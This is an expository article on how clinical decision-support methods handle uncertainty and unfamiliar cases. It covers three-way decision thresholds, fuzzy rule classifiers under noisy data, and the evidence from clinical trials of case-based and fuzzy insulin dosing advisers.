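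Similar overall accuracy is a good result for a handheld computer of that time, and better evidence than a test on old charts. But the system could still be less safe than the doctors, because overall accuracy counts every error equally. With the mix of children in the 647 charts, a program that handled every "resolution" and surgical case correctly but sent home every child who was not yet diagnosed would be 91 percent accurate. A doctor with the same accuracy who erred by keeping healthy children overnight would do far less harm. The trial used new patients, but it took place at the hospital that had supplied the charts, so it did not test the system in a new setting.

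Later research on children's triage has largely moved to learned models. The 2026 review *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* describes the field in terms of random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. In 2024, Schipper et al. reported that two learned models matched or surpassed emergency physicians at detecting appendicitis. The potential gain was largest when there were no laboratory results.

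Even accurate advice may change little in practice. Health Imaging reported on a trial, led by Anupam Kharbanda, that randomly assigned groups to use or not use a different support tool for suspected appendicitis in community emergency departments. The tool was feasible and safe but did not significantly reduce imaging overall, although one health system used CT scans more appropriately for children at low and moderate risk.

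### Accept, reject or defer

Around 2010, the computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed rough sets into a method called three-way decisions, which derives the boundary region from the costs of errors. Let *p* be the share of matching past patients who had appendicitis. A hospital can accept the diagnosis and call a surgeon, reject it and send the child home, or defer and keep the child for observation. Suppose a needless call costs *F*, a missed appendicitis costs *M*, observation costs *d* either way, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then (1 − *p*) × *F* for calling the surgeon, *p* × *M* for sending the child home, and *d* for observation. Comparing each of the first two with the third gives the thresholds:

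call the surgeon if *p* ≥ 1 − *d*/*F*

send the child home if *p* ≤ *d*/*M*

and observe the child if *p* lies between the two. With *F* = 10, *M* = 50 and *d* = 2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.04.

| Share with appendicitis | Cost of calling the surgeon | Cost of sending home | Cost of observing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.8 | 1 | 2 | Send home |
| 0.50 | 5 | 25 | 2 | Observe |
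| 0.90 | 1 | 45 | 2 | Call the surgeon |

The middle row is the group of patients 3 and 4. (Yao's full version lets observation cost more for a sick child, who loses time, which moves both thresholds.)

These harm values are invented, but under any plausible values a missed appendicitis is much worse than a needless call, so the two thresholds should not be symmetrical. The Ottawa rules used the same 80 percent standard for every outcome, so they could advise sending a child home when up to 20 percent of similar children had needed more care, five times the share these values allow. The blood-count models for sepsis described earlier withheld an answer between 0.25 and 0.75. By the same formulas, those cut-offs are right only if missing sepsis is no worse than a false alarm.

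That sepsis study also comes closest to testing three-way decisions under shift, since it applied its two cut-offs in new hospitals and found fewer errors among the cases it answered. But its probabilities came from ordinary learned models, and deriving thresholds from costs does not keep the probabilities correct. Suppose 3 percent of a group had appendicitis at a clinic where 10 percent of all children with abdominal pain have it. At a hospital where 30 percent have it, and the findings in children with and without appendicitis follow the same pattern as before, the share in that group would be about 11 percent. The system would still use 3 percent and send all these children home, although observation would be the right choice under the same costs.

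Small groups make the risk estimates unreliable even without a shift. Patient 5 is a group of one, with *p* = 0, so under the formula a matching child is perfectly safe to send home. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 4 percent, a hospital would need 74 matching children, none of them with appendicitis. Few combinations of 12 attributes could have that many matches among 647 charts. A system could defer whenever the group is too small, which would also cover the child with a fever and no guarding, whose group is empty, but it would then defer on most children. Using fewer attributes makes the groups larger, but it also mixes children with and without appendicitis, which puts more of them in the boundary.

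## Fuzzy rules tested on deliberately corrupted data

Fuzzy rules replace sharp bands, such as the three temperature ranges in the Ottawa rules, with categories that shade into each other. Their supporters have long claimed that this helps with imperfect data. In most experiments on this claim, researchers deliberately corrupt part of a public dataset and measure how much accuracy the rules lose.

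### From a temperature to a fan speed

A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which each value belongs to a category. It is often a triangle or a trapezoid. Suppose a designer writes two rules for a fan: if the room is warm, run at 40 percent speed, and if the room is hot, run at 90 percent. "Warm" rises from 0 at 20 °C to 1 at 25 °C and falls back to 0 at 30 °C. "Hot" rises from 0 at 25 °C to 1 at 35 °C and stays at 1 above that. At 27 °C the degrees are:

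warm = (30 − 27) ÷ 5 = 0.6

hot = (27 − 25) ÷ 10 = 0.2

A rule fires to the degree that its condition holds, so both rules fire at once. The controller averages their speeds, weighted by these degrees:

speed = (0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 90) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 42 ÷ 0.8 = 52.5 percent

When a rule has several conditions, the program usually takes the lowest of their degrees or multiplies the degrees together. If a patient has a high fever to degree 0.9 and a fast pulse to degree 0.5, a rule that requires both would apply to degree 0.5 by the first method or 0.45 by the second.

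An ordinary pair of rules might switch the fan from 40 to 90 percent at 27.5 °C. If the thermometer then reads 27.6 instead of 27.4, the speed jumps by 50 points. The fuzzy controller changes it by less than 2, because the weighted average spreads the same 50-point change over the five degrees between 25 and 30 °C. The fuzzy fan does react slightly to every error in that range, whereas the ordinary fan reacts only to errors that cross 27.5. But many small adjustments usually do less harm to a machine than one large jump. The encyclopedia article *Fuzzy Logic* gives smooth behaviour as one of two main reasons for using fuzzy controllers. The other is that people can easily read the rules and so build them by trial and error.

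### A room at 60 °C

The same two rules respond very differently to temperatures outside the range the designer had in mind:

| Temperature | Warm | Hot | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0 | 0 | No answer |
| 22 °C | 0.4 | 0 | 40 percent |
| 27 °C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 52.5 percent |
| 35 °C | 0 | 1 | 90 percent |
| 60 °C | 0 | 1 | 90 percent |

The controller responds to a room at 60 °C exactly as it does to one at 35 °C, because the rule fires fully in both cases. Neither the fan speed nor the membership degrees would show that the 60 °C reading is unusual, even though the room may be on fire and a fan could make the fire worse.

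At 15 °C neither rule fires, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The controller could report that no rule covers this case. Whether a fuzzy system can detect an unfamiliar input therefore depends on where its outermost categories end. If "hot" had fallen back to 0 at 45 °C, the controller would have had no output at 60 °C either. But designers often extend the outer categories indefinitely so that the system always produces an output.

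### Wrong labels and wrong inputs in 23 datasets

Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2010), in *A First Study on the Noise Impact in Classes*, added wrong labels to the training data of 23 public datasets. They also corrupted the inputs in a companion paper in Spanish, *Análisis del impacto del ruido en clases y atributos* (2010). To create label noise, they relabeled each example in the largest class as the second-largest class with a probability of 5, 10 or 20 percent. For input noise, they replaced the same percentages of each attribute's values with random numbers from that attribute's range. They left the test data clean.

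The study tested two fuzzy methods. Chi and colleagues' method divides every attribute into evenly spaced categories, such as low, medium and high, and turns each training example into a rule. If two rules have the same conditions but different outcomes, it keeps the one with the greater weight. The other method, PDFC, first trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier that uses selected training examples to place the boundary between classes. It then turns each of those examples into a fuzzy rule.

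| Accuracy, percent | No added noise | 20 percent label noise | 20 percent input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi, 3 categories per attribute | 69.8 | 68.9 | 63.3 |
| Chi, 5 categories | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.4 |
| Chi, 7 categories | 58.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 |
| PDFC, bell-shaped categories | 86.4 | 83.4 | 80.7 |
| PDFC, triangular categories | 88.4 | 83.4 | 85.0 |

The researchers concluded that fuzzy rules tolerate noise well, but they did not test any method without fuzzy sets, so the results don't show whether fuzziness helped. The noise was also milder than the stated percentages suggest. If the largest class makes up 60 percent of a dataset, "20 percent" label noise changes about 12 percent of the labels.

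A small loss of accuracy is also a poor reason to choose a method, as the TableShift benchmark showed for robust learned models. With three categories, Chi's method lost less than 1 point to label noise and PDFC with triangular categories lost 5, but PDFC was still more than 14 points more accurate on the noisy data.

Input noise did the most damage to Chi's method with seven categories per measurement, probably because such fine categories leave too many gaps between rules. One dataset has 178 wines with 13 measurements each. Three categories per measurement allow about 1.6 million combinations and seven allow about 97 billion, so with seven, a new wine is less likely to fall near an existing rule. Noise damaged PDFC much less, and PDFC places its rules where the examples are.

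### Fuzzy rules against trees and forests

*Fuzzy Rule Based Classification Systems versus Crisp Robust Learners* (Sáez, Luengo and Herrera, 2011) compared FURIA, a fuzzy method, with C4.5, a non-fuzzy decision-tree program, on 19 datasets. FURIA learns ordinary rules, softens the ends of their intervals, gives each rule a weight and adds up the support for each class. C4.5 prunes its trees to avoid fitting noise. The researchers again mislabelled part of the largest class, and in a separate test changed labels at random across all classes.

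| Accuracy, percent | No added noise | 20 percent noise in the largest class | 20 percent noise across all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FURIA | 85.8 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| C4.5 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| FURIA's lead | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

FURIA was significantly more accurate than C4.5 at every noise level, but it was already ahead on the original data. Its lead widened when noise was added across all classes, which is evidence that it tolerates wrong labels better, but not when noise was added to the largest class. C4.5 also built larger models as it fitted the errors. At 20 percent noise, its number of rules had risen by 18 or 30 percent, depending on the type of noise, while FURIA's had fallen by 10 or 8 percent.

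Sáez and colleagues credited FURIA's tolerance of corrupted data to its soft intervals, its rule weights and the way it combines several rules. Only the soft intervals need fuzzy sets, since ordinary classifiers can also weight and combine rules. A fairer test of fuzziness would compare FURIA with and without soft intervals and keep everything else the same.

De Matteis, Marcelloni and Segatori came closer to this in *A New Approach to Fuzzy Random Forest Generation*. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different sample of the data. The researchers compared a forest of fuzzy trees with an ordinary one on 28 datasets and randomly changed labels in the training data.

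| Accuracy, percent | No added noise | 10 percent noise | 20 percent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy forest | 81.6 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| Ordinary forest | 81.2 | 79.9 | 77.4 |

The difference was statistically significant only at 20 percent noise, and barely (p = 0.045). Almost all of the fuzzy forest's lead without noise comes from a single dataset of 151 examples. If that dataset is excluded, the lead grows from about zero without noise to 0.7 points at 20 percent noise. Fuzziness may therefore help a little when many labels are wrong.

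Combining many trees seems to matter more. De Matteis and colleagues also ran FURIA on 23 of the original datasets, where it averaged 80.3 percent. The ordinary forest averaged 81.8 percent on the same 23.

Without added noise, fuzzy and ordinary rules may perform about equally well. Jara (2009), in *Crisp classifiers vs. fuzzy classifiers*, compared two fuzzy rule learners with two ordinary ones on 12 public datasets and found no significant difference, although a test on only 12 datasets could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

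*Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (2025) provides stronger support for soft boundaries. It compared related rule-learning systems with sharp and fuzzy rules, and the system with sharp rules was the least accurate on a problem with noisy inputs. According to the paper, noise hurts sharp rules even when they suit the shape of the boundary between the classes.

### Small errors in a new case

Sáez, De Matteis and their colleagues corrupted the training data and tested on clean cases. A doctor often has the opposite problem, a sound model but a slightly wrong reading. In theory, fuzzy categories should help, because a small error changes a case's degree of membership only slightly. But nobody had tested this empirically, according to *On the stability of fuzzy classifiers to noise induction* (Fumanal-Idocin, Bustince and colleagues, 2023).

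Researchers made small and then progressively larger changes to test cases and compared how fuzzy and ordinary classifiers responded. The fuzzy classifiers' performance changed more smoothly, and how much more smoothly depended on the kind of fuzzy set. The researchers also found that trying to make classifiers more resistant to small changes could lower their overall performance.

In an extreme case, a fan that always runs at 60 percent is unaffected by thermometer errors, but it also does not respond to heat. Likewise, a sepsis score that barely changes when a laboratory slightly misreads a patient's lactate will barely change when the lactate really does rise by that amount. A designer has to decide how large a change is likely to be an error, and that size may differ between instruments.

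### The same decisions without fuzzy sets

A fan can run at 52.5 percent, but a doctor must either refer a child to a surgeon or not. Suppose the fan also had only two speeds, and the controller followed whichever rule fired more strongly. The "warm" and "hot" rules fire equally strongly at about 28.3 °C, so the fan would run at 40 percent below that temperature and 90 percent above it. An ordinary rule with a threshold of 28.3 °C would do the same, and an error of a tenth of a degree near the threshold could change the output of either rule.

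*Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2025) turned this observation into a general method. For a fuzzy classifier in which the strongest rule decides, the algorithm finds each region of inputs where the same group of rules fires. Within each region, it writes non-fuzzy conditions that test which rule is strongest. The resulting rules make the same decision as the fuzzy classifier for every possible input.

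In one example, the fuzzy rules assign a case to class 0 if measurement *X*₁ is low, class 1 if *X*₂ is high and class 2 if *X*₁ is high. The degree to which *X*₁ counts as low falls from 1 to 0 as the measurement rises from 1.12 to 4.96, and the degree to which *X*₂ counts as high rises from 0 to 1 between 1.19 and 3.88. A case with both measurements at 2 is low on *X*₁ to degree 0.77 and high on *X*₂ to degree 0.30, so it goes to class 0. The algorithm replaces these three fuzzy rules with six ordinary rules. In general, *N* fuzzy rules need at most *N* × 2^(*N*−1) ordinary ones, or 5,120 for ten fuzzy rules.

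The researchers applied the method to five public datasets, using four settings of their fuzzy classifier. The table compares the most accurate setting for each dataset, a choice that favours the fuzzy classifier, with RIPPER, the program whose ordinary rules FURIA makes fuzzy.

| Dataset | Fuzzy rules | Equivalent ordinary rules | Fuzzy accuracy | RIPPER's rules | RIPPER's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
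| Appendicitis | 8 | 44 | 91 percent | 2 | 86 percent |
| Iris flowers | 5 | 16 | 98 percent | 3 | 94 percent |
| Australian | 3 | 4 | 86 percent | 4 | 86 percent |
| Magic | 6 | 143 | 81 percent | 27 | 85 percent |
| Vehicle | 10 | 1,024 | 55 percent | 16 | 68 percent |

Fuzzy rules can thus describe complicated boundaries compactly. An ordinary rule with a fixed range for each measurement can only mark out a box, whereas comparing two degrees can produce a slanting line. This flexibility sometimes improves accuracy, but not always, as the table shows.

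Eyke Hüllermeier, who helped develop FURIA, questioned whether the flexibility needs fuzzy sets. His paper *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?* (2015) points out that most fuzzy classifiers take ordinary numbers and return an ordinary label, as other classifiers do, and that a more flexible model without fuzzy sets could bring the same benefit. PDFC illustrates this, since it trains a support vector machine and then rewrites the result as fuzzy rules. Hüllermeier did see some advantages in fuzzy methods, such as finer scores. An ordinary decision tree gives many patients the same score, while a fuzzy tree can rank them, which would help a nurse decide whom to see first.

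Hüllermeier was also sceptical that fuzzy rules learned from data are easy to read. An expert who writes a rule about "medium" petals knows what she means by the word, but a category that a program fits to a sample of flowers may match nobody's idea of medium. In that case, "between 3.5 and 5.1" would be clearer. Accurate models may also need hundreds of rules. He noted that medical researchers, who care a great deal about understanding their models, mostly use logistic regression, in which each weight shows how strongly one factor affects the prediction.

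### Degrees of truth and probabilities

A membership degree looks like a probability, and researchers have argued for decades about whether it can replace one. *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty* (Holtzman and Breese, 1985) argues that decision support systems should use only probabilities. It cites the statistician Dennis Lindley's result that, under weak assumptions, a system using another measure of uncertainty, such as fuzzy sets, will in some situations recommend an action that is certain to leave the person who follows it worse off.

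Nine years later, Charles Elkan started a larger debate when he asked, in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), why a method with such disputed foundations worked so well in products such as camcorders and automatic gearboxes. He credited the simplicity of fuzzy controllers, which usually have fewer than 100 rules, do not feed one rule's conclusion into another, and get their numbers from repeated tuning. He thought other kinds of numerical rules would work equally well with the same tuning.

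The journal published Elkan's article with replies. Hamid Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at NASA, argued that fuzzy sets had the benefit of needing few rules, because each rule covers a wide range and the controller fills in the values between them. Elkan agreed that this was useful, but doubted that it could reduce the knowledge a complex system needs by more than about a factor of ten.

Elkan's more important finding for decision support came from a search of databases of more than 1.3 million papers. He found no report of an expert system in regular use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Defenders of fuzzy logic named several such systems, including CADIAG-2, a medical diagnosis program. Elkan replied that the papers on CADIAG-2 described clinical trials, and that most of the other examples were prototypes or development tools.

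Part of the dispute concerned logic. The standard fuzzy formulas are:

"not A" = 1 − A

"A and B" = the smaller of A and B

"A or B" = the larger of A and B

In ordinary logic, "not (A and not B)" means the same as "B, or neither A nor B", because both are false only when A is true and B is false. But if A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4, the fuzzy formulas give 0.8 for the first statement and 0.6 for the second. Elkan proved that if the two must always agree, at most two truth values remain, so fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary logic.

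Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that fuzzy logic had never accepted this equivalence, which depends on the law that either a statement or its negation is true. Fuzzy logic deliberately drops that law. Bělohlávek and Klir were still clarifying the result 13 years later, in *On Elkan's theorems* (2007). The reply removes the contradiction, but an engineer who uses ordinary logic to simplify a set of fuzzy rules can still change their output by accident.

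Uncertainty about facts causes more serious trouble. In de Silva and Attikiouzel's example, John Doe's plane has crashed and nobody knows whether he survived. If a system gives "John Doe is alive" a degree of 0.5, the fuzzy formulas give 0.5 to "John Doe is dead" and also to "John Doe is both dead and alive". Anyone who treated the last degree as a fair betting price would pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if he is both, and would be certain to lose the money, which is the kind of loss Lindley's result describes.

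Dubois and his co-authors would say that the example misuses fuzzy logic. A man 1.75 metres tall can be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5 because "tall" is vague, but John Doe is either alive or dead, and we don't know which. They use possibility theory for unknown facts, which is related to fuzzy logic but has different formulas. Under possibility theory, "alive" and "dead" are each fully possible, and "both" is impossible.

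Fixed formulas also don't account for how findings are related. If two findings have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the probability that both are present can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how often they occur together, but the fuzzy formula always gives 0.5. A diagnostic system using this formula would treat two unrelated symptoms the same as two that nearly always appear together.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, accepted part of Elkan's criticism. He replied that control problems mainly involve imprecision, while expert systems have to deal with both imprecision and uncertainty. He thought that all existing expert systems, whatever their method, had serious shortcomings in handling uncertainty, and he expected fuzzy logic to become part of the solution.

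The exchange supports using fuzzy degrees for vague categories and probabilities for unknown facts. But Elkan suggested that probability might cover vagueness too. The degree to which someone 1.80 metres in height is tall could be the probability that people would call them tall. Calling 38.9 °C a high fever to degree 0.9 would then mean that nine doctors in ten would use the term, which a survey could check.

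Hüllermeier points out that without an interpretation of this kind, it is often unclear what a degree means or how to test it. A hospital can check whether predicted sepsis risks are well calibrated, but a rule that fires to degree 0.7 provides no comparable prediction to check. A doctor who reads that degree as a 70 percent risk may be badly misled.

### Type-2 and neuro-fuzzy systems

Experts may disagree about where a category begins. An ordinary fuzzy set doesn't show this disagreement, because it gives each value one exact degree of membership in the category. A type-2 fuzzy set makes that degree uncertain, most simply by giving it a lower and an upper limit.

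Suppose some people think the degree of "hot" should rise from 0 to 1 between 24 and 34 °C, and others between 26 and 36 °C. At 27 °C the degree of "hot" lies between 0.1 and 0.3. With "warm" still at 0.6, the fan speed lies between 47 and 57 percent, and the controller can use the middle of that range. At 60 °C everyone agrees that the room is hot, so both limits are 1 and the speed is exactly 90 percent. The range reflects disagreement about the word "hot", so it is widest near the boundary and disappears for the strangest inputs.

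Neuro-fuzzy systems learn their categories from data. A program adjusts the position and width of each category, and the output of each rule, step by step to reduce the error on past examples, much as it would train a neural network. The result looks like a set of rules, but it depends on its training data like any other learned model.

Many of these systems use bell-shaped categories, whose degrees of membership approach 0 but never reach it. Suppose "warm" is centred on 25 °C and "hot" on 35 °C, each with a standard deviation of 5. At 60 °C, "hot" has a degree of about 0.000004, and "warm" is far smaller. Both degrees are tiny because neither rule was meant for this temperature. But the weighted average divides by their sum, so "hot" gets almost all the weight and the fan again runs at 90 percent. A designer could detect such inputs by checking the sum before dividing, and have the system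 abstain when the sum is very small.

*A Self-Constructing Multi-Expert Fuzzy System for High-dimensional Data Classification* (2024) tested newer systems of this kind after adding random noise to each dataset. Its own method, which combines several fuzzy classifiers, did best on eleven datasets and was the most robust of the seven methods overall. The paper attributes this largely to the diversity of the combined rules, and suggests that adding too many modules to a single fuzzy classifier can make it perform worse on noisy data. Both explanations fit the random forest results, where combining many models seemed to matter more than softening their boundaries.

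### Why noise tests cannot stand in for a new hospital

Few studies seem to have tested fuzzy classifiers under a real distribution shift, such as data from a new hospital or a later year. The noise experiments are a poor substitute because random errors and distribution shifts harm a model in different ways.

A method that draws on many examples can tolerate some random labeling errors. If a tenth of the patients with a certain finding have the wrong label, the other nine tenths still indicate the right diagnosis. After concept drift, however, most new patients with that finding may have a different disease, in which case the old examples consistently indicate the wrong one.

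The same difference applies to the fan. The fuzzy controller will make small errors in both directions if its thermometer sometimes reads half a degree too high and sometimes half a degree too low. But if someone installs a thermometer that reports Fahrenheit, a pleasant room at 22 °C will read 71.6, and the fan will run at 90 percent all day.

Some fuzzy methods also give an answer when no rule covers a case, which discards a signal that can warn users the case is unfamiliar. FURIA "stretches" its rules in this situation by removing the first condition that fails and every condition after it, so it has an answer for every test case. For example, a rule might predict sepsis if the neutrophil count is high, the temperature is high and the patient is over 60. For a newborn with a high neutrophil count and a normal temperature, only the neutrophil condition remains, and the rule now supports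 a prediction of sepsis.

A useful experiment would use the TableShift tasks to compare RIPPER's rules before and after softening, with boosted trees as a baseline. It would show whether soft boundaries help with unfamiliar schools, regions or patients, or only with noise. Expert-written rules need a different test. For example, a doctor's fuzzy rules for adjusting insulin may work in a new clinic because they are based on physiology instead of one hospital's records, but only a trial with patients can show whether they do.

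## Case-based, fuzzy and Bayesian insulin advisers in clinical trials

Researchers have tried case-based, fuzzy and Bayesian insulin systems on people with type 1 diabetes, sometimes in randomized trials. In this disease the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. Most people with the disease inject a long-acting (basal) dose, usually once a day, and a fast-acting dose before each meal. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise above 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which over the years can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much can push glucose below 3.9 mmol/L (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to a seizure, coma or death.

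Many people work out the mealtime dose with a calculator on a phone, pump or glucose meter. Vettoretti, Cappon and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, give the standard formula:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate (the ratio) and lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L (the correction factor). For a 60-gram meal, with glucose at 9 mmol/L, a target of 6 and half a unit still active from an earlier dose, the new dose is 6 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5 units. If the meal actually contained 50 grams, that dose is one unit too high, and glucose would end up at 3 mmol/L instead of 6, which is hypoglycaemia.

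The carbohydrate count is the person's own estimate, and every glucose reading has some error. The right ratio also changes with the time of day, exercise, illness and stress. This is a form of concept drift, because the same meal at the same glucose level can then need a different dose. A person's first high fever is also a novel condition, since their records don't show how much insulin they need during one. An ordinary calculator keeps using the old settings until somebody changes them, often at a clinic visit months later.

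### A ratio for each kind of meal

ABC4D, a phone app from Imperial College London, keeps the standard formula but uses case-based reasoning to adjust the carbohydrate ratio. In *Clinical safety and feasibility of the Advanced Bolus Calculator*, Reddy, Pesl and colleagues explain that each case describes a kind of meal, such as dinner after exercise, and stores a ratio for it. The app starts with three cases, for breakfast, lunch and dinner, which hold the user's existing ratios. Before a meal, it looks for a similar case and calculates the dose from that case's ratio.

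Once a week, the software checks the sensor readings after each meal and revises the ratios. If glucose stayed above target after every breakfast, it might change a ratio of 10 grams of carbohydrate per unit of insulin to 9, which raises the dose for 60 grams from 6 units to 6.7. Each revision can change a ratio by at most 20 percent.

This is harder than the spam filter's task. A user who corrects a spam filter supplies the right label, but a high glucose reading shows only that the dose was too small for that meal, not what the right dose was. Many meals also provide no usable feedback. The software ignores a meal if the person took extra insulin within four hours, and usually if they ate again in that time, because the extra insulin or food also affects later glucose readings.

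When no stored case is similar enough, ABC4D creates a new one with a preset ratio that clinicians consider safe. This is more cautious than borrowing a ratio from the nearest case, however distant, but the preset ratio is not adjusted for the new situation. Someone whose fever has sharply raised their need for insulin would probably get too little at first, and the app could not correct the ratio until the next weekly revision, when the fever might be over.

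### From virtual patients to real ones

The developers first tested the method on a simulator built by the Universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted this simulator in place of preclinical trials for some insulin treatments. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the simulator's model of glucose came from measurements of 204 healthy people.

Herrero, Pesl and colleagues (2015), in *Advanced Insulin Bolus Advisor Based on Run-To-Run Control and Case-Based Reasoning*, modified the simulator to include changes in insulin sensitivity and errors in glucose readings and carbohydrate counts. The case-based adviser eliminated hypoglycaemia in 20 virtual patients. The researchers also tested a version that revised doses from one period to the next without separate cases. Adding the cases lowered the adults' average glucose from 9.2 to 8.3 mmol/L. The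 adolescents' average fell less, from 9.3 to 9.0, and the drop could have been chance (p = 0.06). However, the adolescents still had some hypoglycaemia when the adviser ran without the cases. This comparison isolates the effect of the cases, but only in simulated patients whose errors and changes the researchers had programmed.

Reddy and colleagues then gave the app to ten adults for six weeks. The median number of hypoglycaemic episodes after meals fell from 4.5 in the first week to 2.0 in the last, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The last week also had 18 percent fewer meals to analyse. The study had no control group, and the participants saw the study team every week, so they might have improved with an ordinary calculator too. One participant had flu-like symptoms in the final week, and the researchers left out that week's sensor data. This is understandable in a small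 safety study, but it removed a rare chance to see how the adviser performed during illness.

*Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (2023) reports the randomized trial. Each of 37 adults was to use ABC4D for 12 weeks and a non-adaptive calculator for another 12, in random order, with a six-week break between. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of the day that glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. Among the 33 people included in the analysis, the median change was +0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and +1.9 with the non-adaptive calculator (p = 0.53).

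### The method, the users or the sample

Participants accepted 78.7 percent of ABC4D's meal doses, against 93.5 percent of the ordinary calculator's, and when they changed a dose, they cut ABC4D's by more. The researchers suggest that this limited the adviser's effectiveness. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, by contrast, 25 users accepted 91 percent of a new calculator's doses unchanged and 89 percent of the standard one's.

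Rejecting one recommended dose in five should reduce a real benefit but not remove it, unless people mostly rejected the doses that differed from what they would usually take. This is a serious possibility, because an adaptive calculator can help only when people take those doses. But poor advice may also cause low acceptance. Someone who has had hypoglycaemia after following a recommendation has good reason to take less insulin the next time.

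A similar adviser, PEPPER, did no better, even though its users accepted more of its doses. Developed by a European project, it combines case-based doses with a safety system that forecasts glucose, sounds alarms and limits extreme doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that users accepted 87 percent of its doses. *Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system* (Avari, Leal and colleagues) compared it with an ordinary calculator in a crossover trial of 54 people. Time in range was 62.5 percent with PEPPER and 58.4 percent with the calculator, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Earlier, *A CBR-based bolus recommender system for type 1 diabetes* had found more time in range in simulated adults.

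The small sample explains PEPPER's result better than ABC4D's. A gain of 4 points would matter to patients, and the PEPPER trial could easily have missed it, especially since it ended early for some participants when the pump's manufacturer left the market. In the ABC4D trial, the ordinary calculator came out slightly ahead, so there is no sign of a benefit that a larger trial would have confirmed. Crossover trials also need fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison, but someone who uses the adviser first may carry what they learned into the second period.

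The method has limits that could explain both results. Neither adviser changed the basal dose, and if that dose is wrong, better mealtime ratios can only partly make up for it. Cases are also scarce. PEPPER judged similarity by nine features, including time of day, physical activity, alcohol, stress and fever. Even if each feature had only two values, there would be 512 combinations. A typical participant recorded about four meals a day, or 336 in 12 weeks. Most of those meals would be ordinary, and for them a single adjustable ratio may work as well as separate cases. Unusual meals, where separate cases should help most, seldom recur often enough for the software to revise their cases.

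The participants also had little room to improve. Their median HbA1c at the start of the ABC4D trial was 7.7 percent, and a common goal is below 7 percent. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Unsworth (2023), in *Clinical evaluation of an adaptive decision support system for insulin dose adjustment*, says the trial was designed to show that ABC4D was no worse than the calculator. ABC4D adapted its doses without a clinician's approval, which could free time in appointments even if glucose does not improve.

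The gap between simulation and trial is therefore unlikely to have one cause. Virtual patients do not refuse doses, and their needs change in ways the programmers chose. Other kinds of adviser also do well under those conditions. *Personalized insulin adjustment with reinforcement learning* reports that a learned adviser raised time in range by 9.5 points in simulated patients, more than twice the difference in the PEPPER trial. A simulation can show that an algorithm is unsafe or ineffective even under favourable conditions, but success in simulation is weak evidence that the algorithm will benefit patients.

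### Fuzzy controllers

Engineers have mostly used fuzzy insulin rules in the artificial pancreas, where a control program connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. The program adjusts the flow of insulin without anyone's approval, so this is decision automation rather than decision support.

*An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* (Dermawan and Purbayanto, 2022) describes a fuzzy controller by Mauseth and colleagues. Its rules, written with an expert clinician, use the glucose level, its slope and its acceleration. A level of 10 mmol/L can call for very different doses depending on the slope and acceleration. If glucose is rising faster and faster, the person has probably just eaten and needs more insulin. If the rise is slowing, the peak is near, and a large dose could cause hypoglycaemia later. Fuzzy categories let the dose change gradually between these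 situations.

MD-Logic, a separate fuzzy controller, uses sensor readings over time and data from the pump. Its developers tested it at night, when people neither eat nor exercise and control is easier. Ziegler, Liberman and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced Worries of Hypoglycaemia, High Satisfaction, and Increased Perceived Ease of Use*, reported that after four nights with it at home, users worried less about hypoglycaemia and were satisfied with the system. Those opinions matter for whether people will use a controller, but they do not measure how well it controls glucose.

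MD-Logic has since gone into commercial pumps. Dermawan and Purbayanto describe an advanced hybrid system in which MD-Logic automatically adjusts the background flow of insulin and gives correction doses. They say that many clinical studies have validated the algorithm. In a hybrid system the user still helps with mealtime doses. When people switch to such a system from injections or an older pump, any improvement could come from the sensor, the pump or the automatic corrections as well as from the fuzzy rules.

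### An adviser compared with physicians

Some of the people behind MD-Logic also tested the DreaMed Advisor, which recommends changes to a pump's settings. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) compared it with physicians for six months in young people with type 1 diabetes. The NextDREAM Consortium (2020), which ran the trial, says that both groups had their doses adjusted every three weeks and that the physicians came from specialized academic diabetes centres. Glucose control was statistically similar in the two groups, and the Advisor met the trial's standard for being no worse than the physicians.

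This is a demanding comparison, because few patients get a specialist's attention every three weeks. But "as good as a physician" is a loose standard. *Adjustment of Insulin Pump Settings in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, by Nimri, Oron and Muller, found that physicians differed considerably in the changes they recommended. The Advisor's recommendations were similar to the physicians'.

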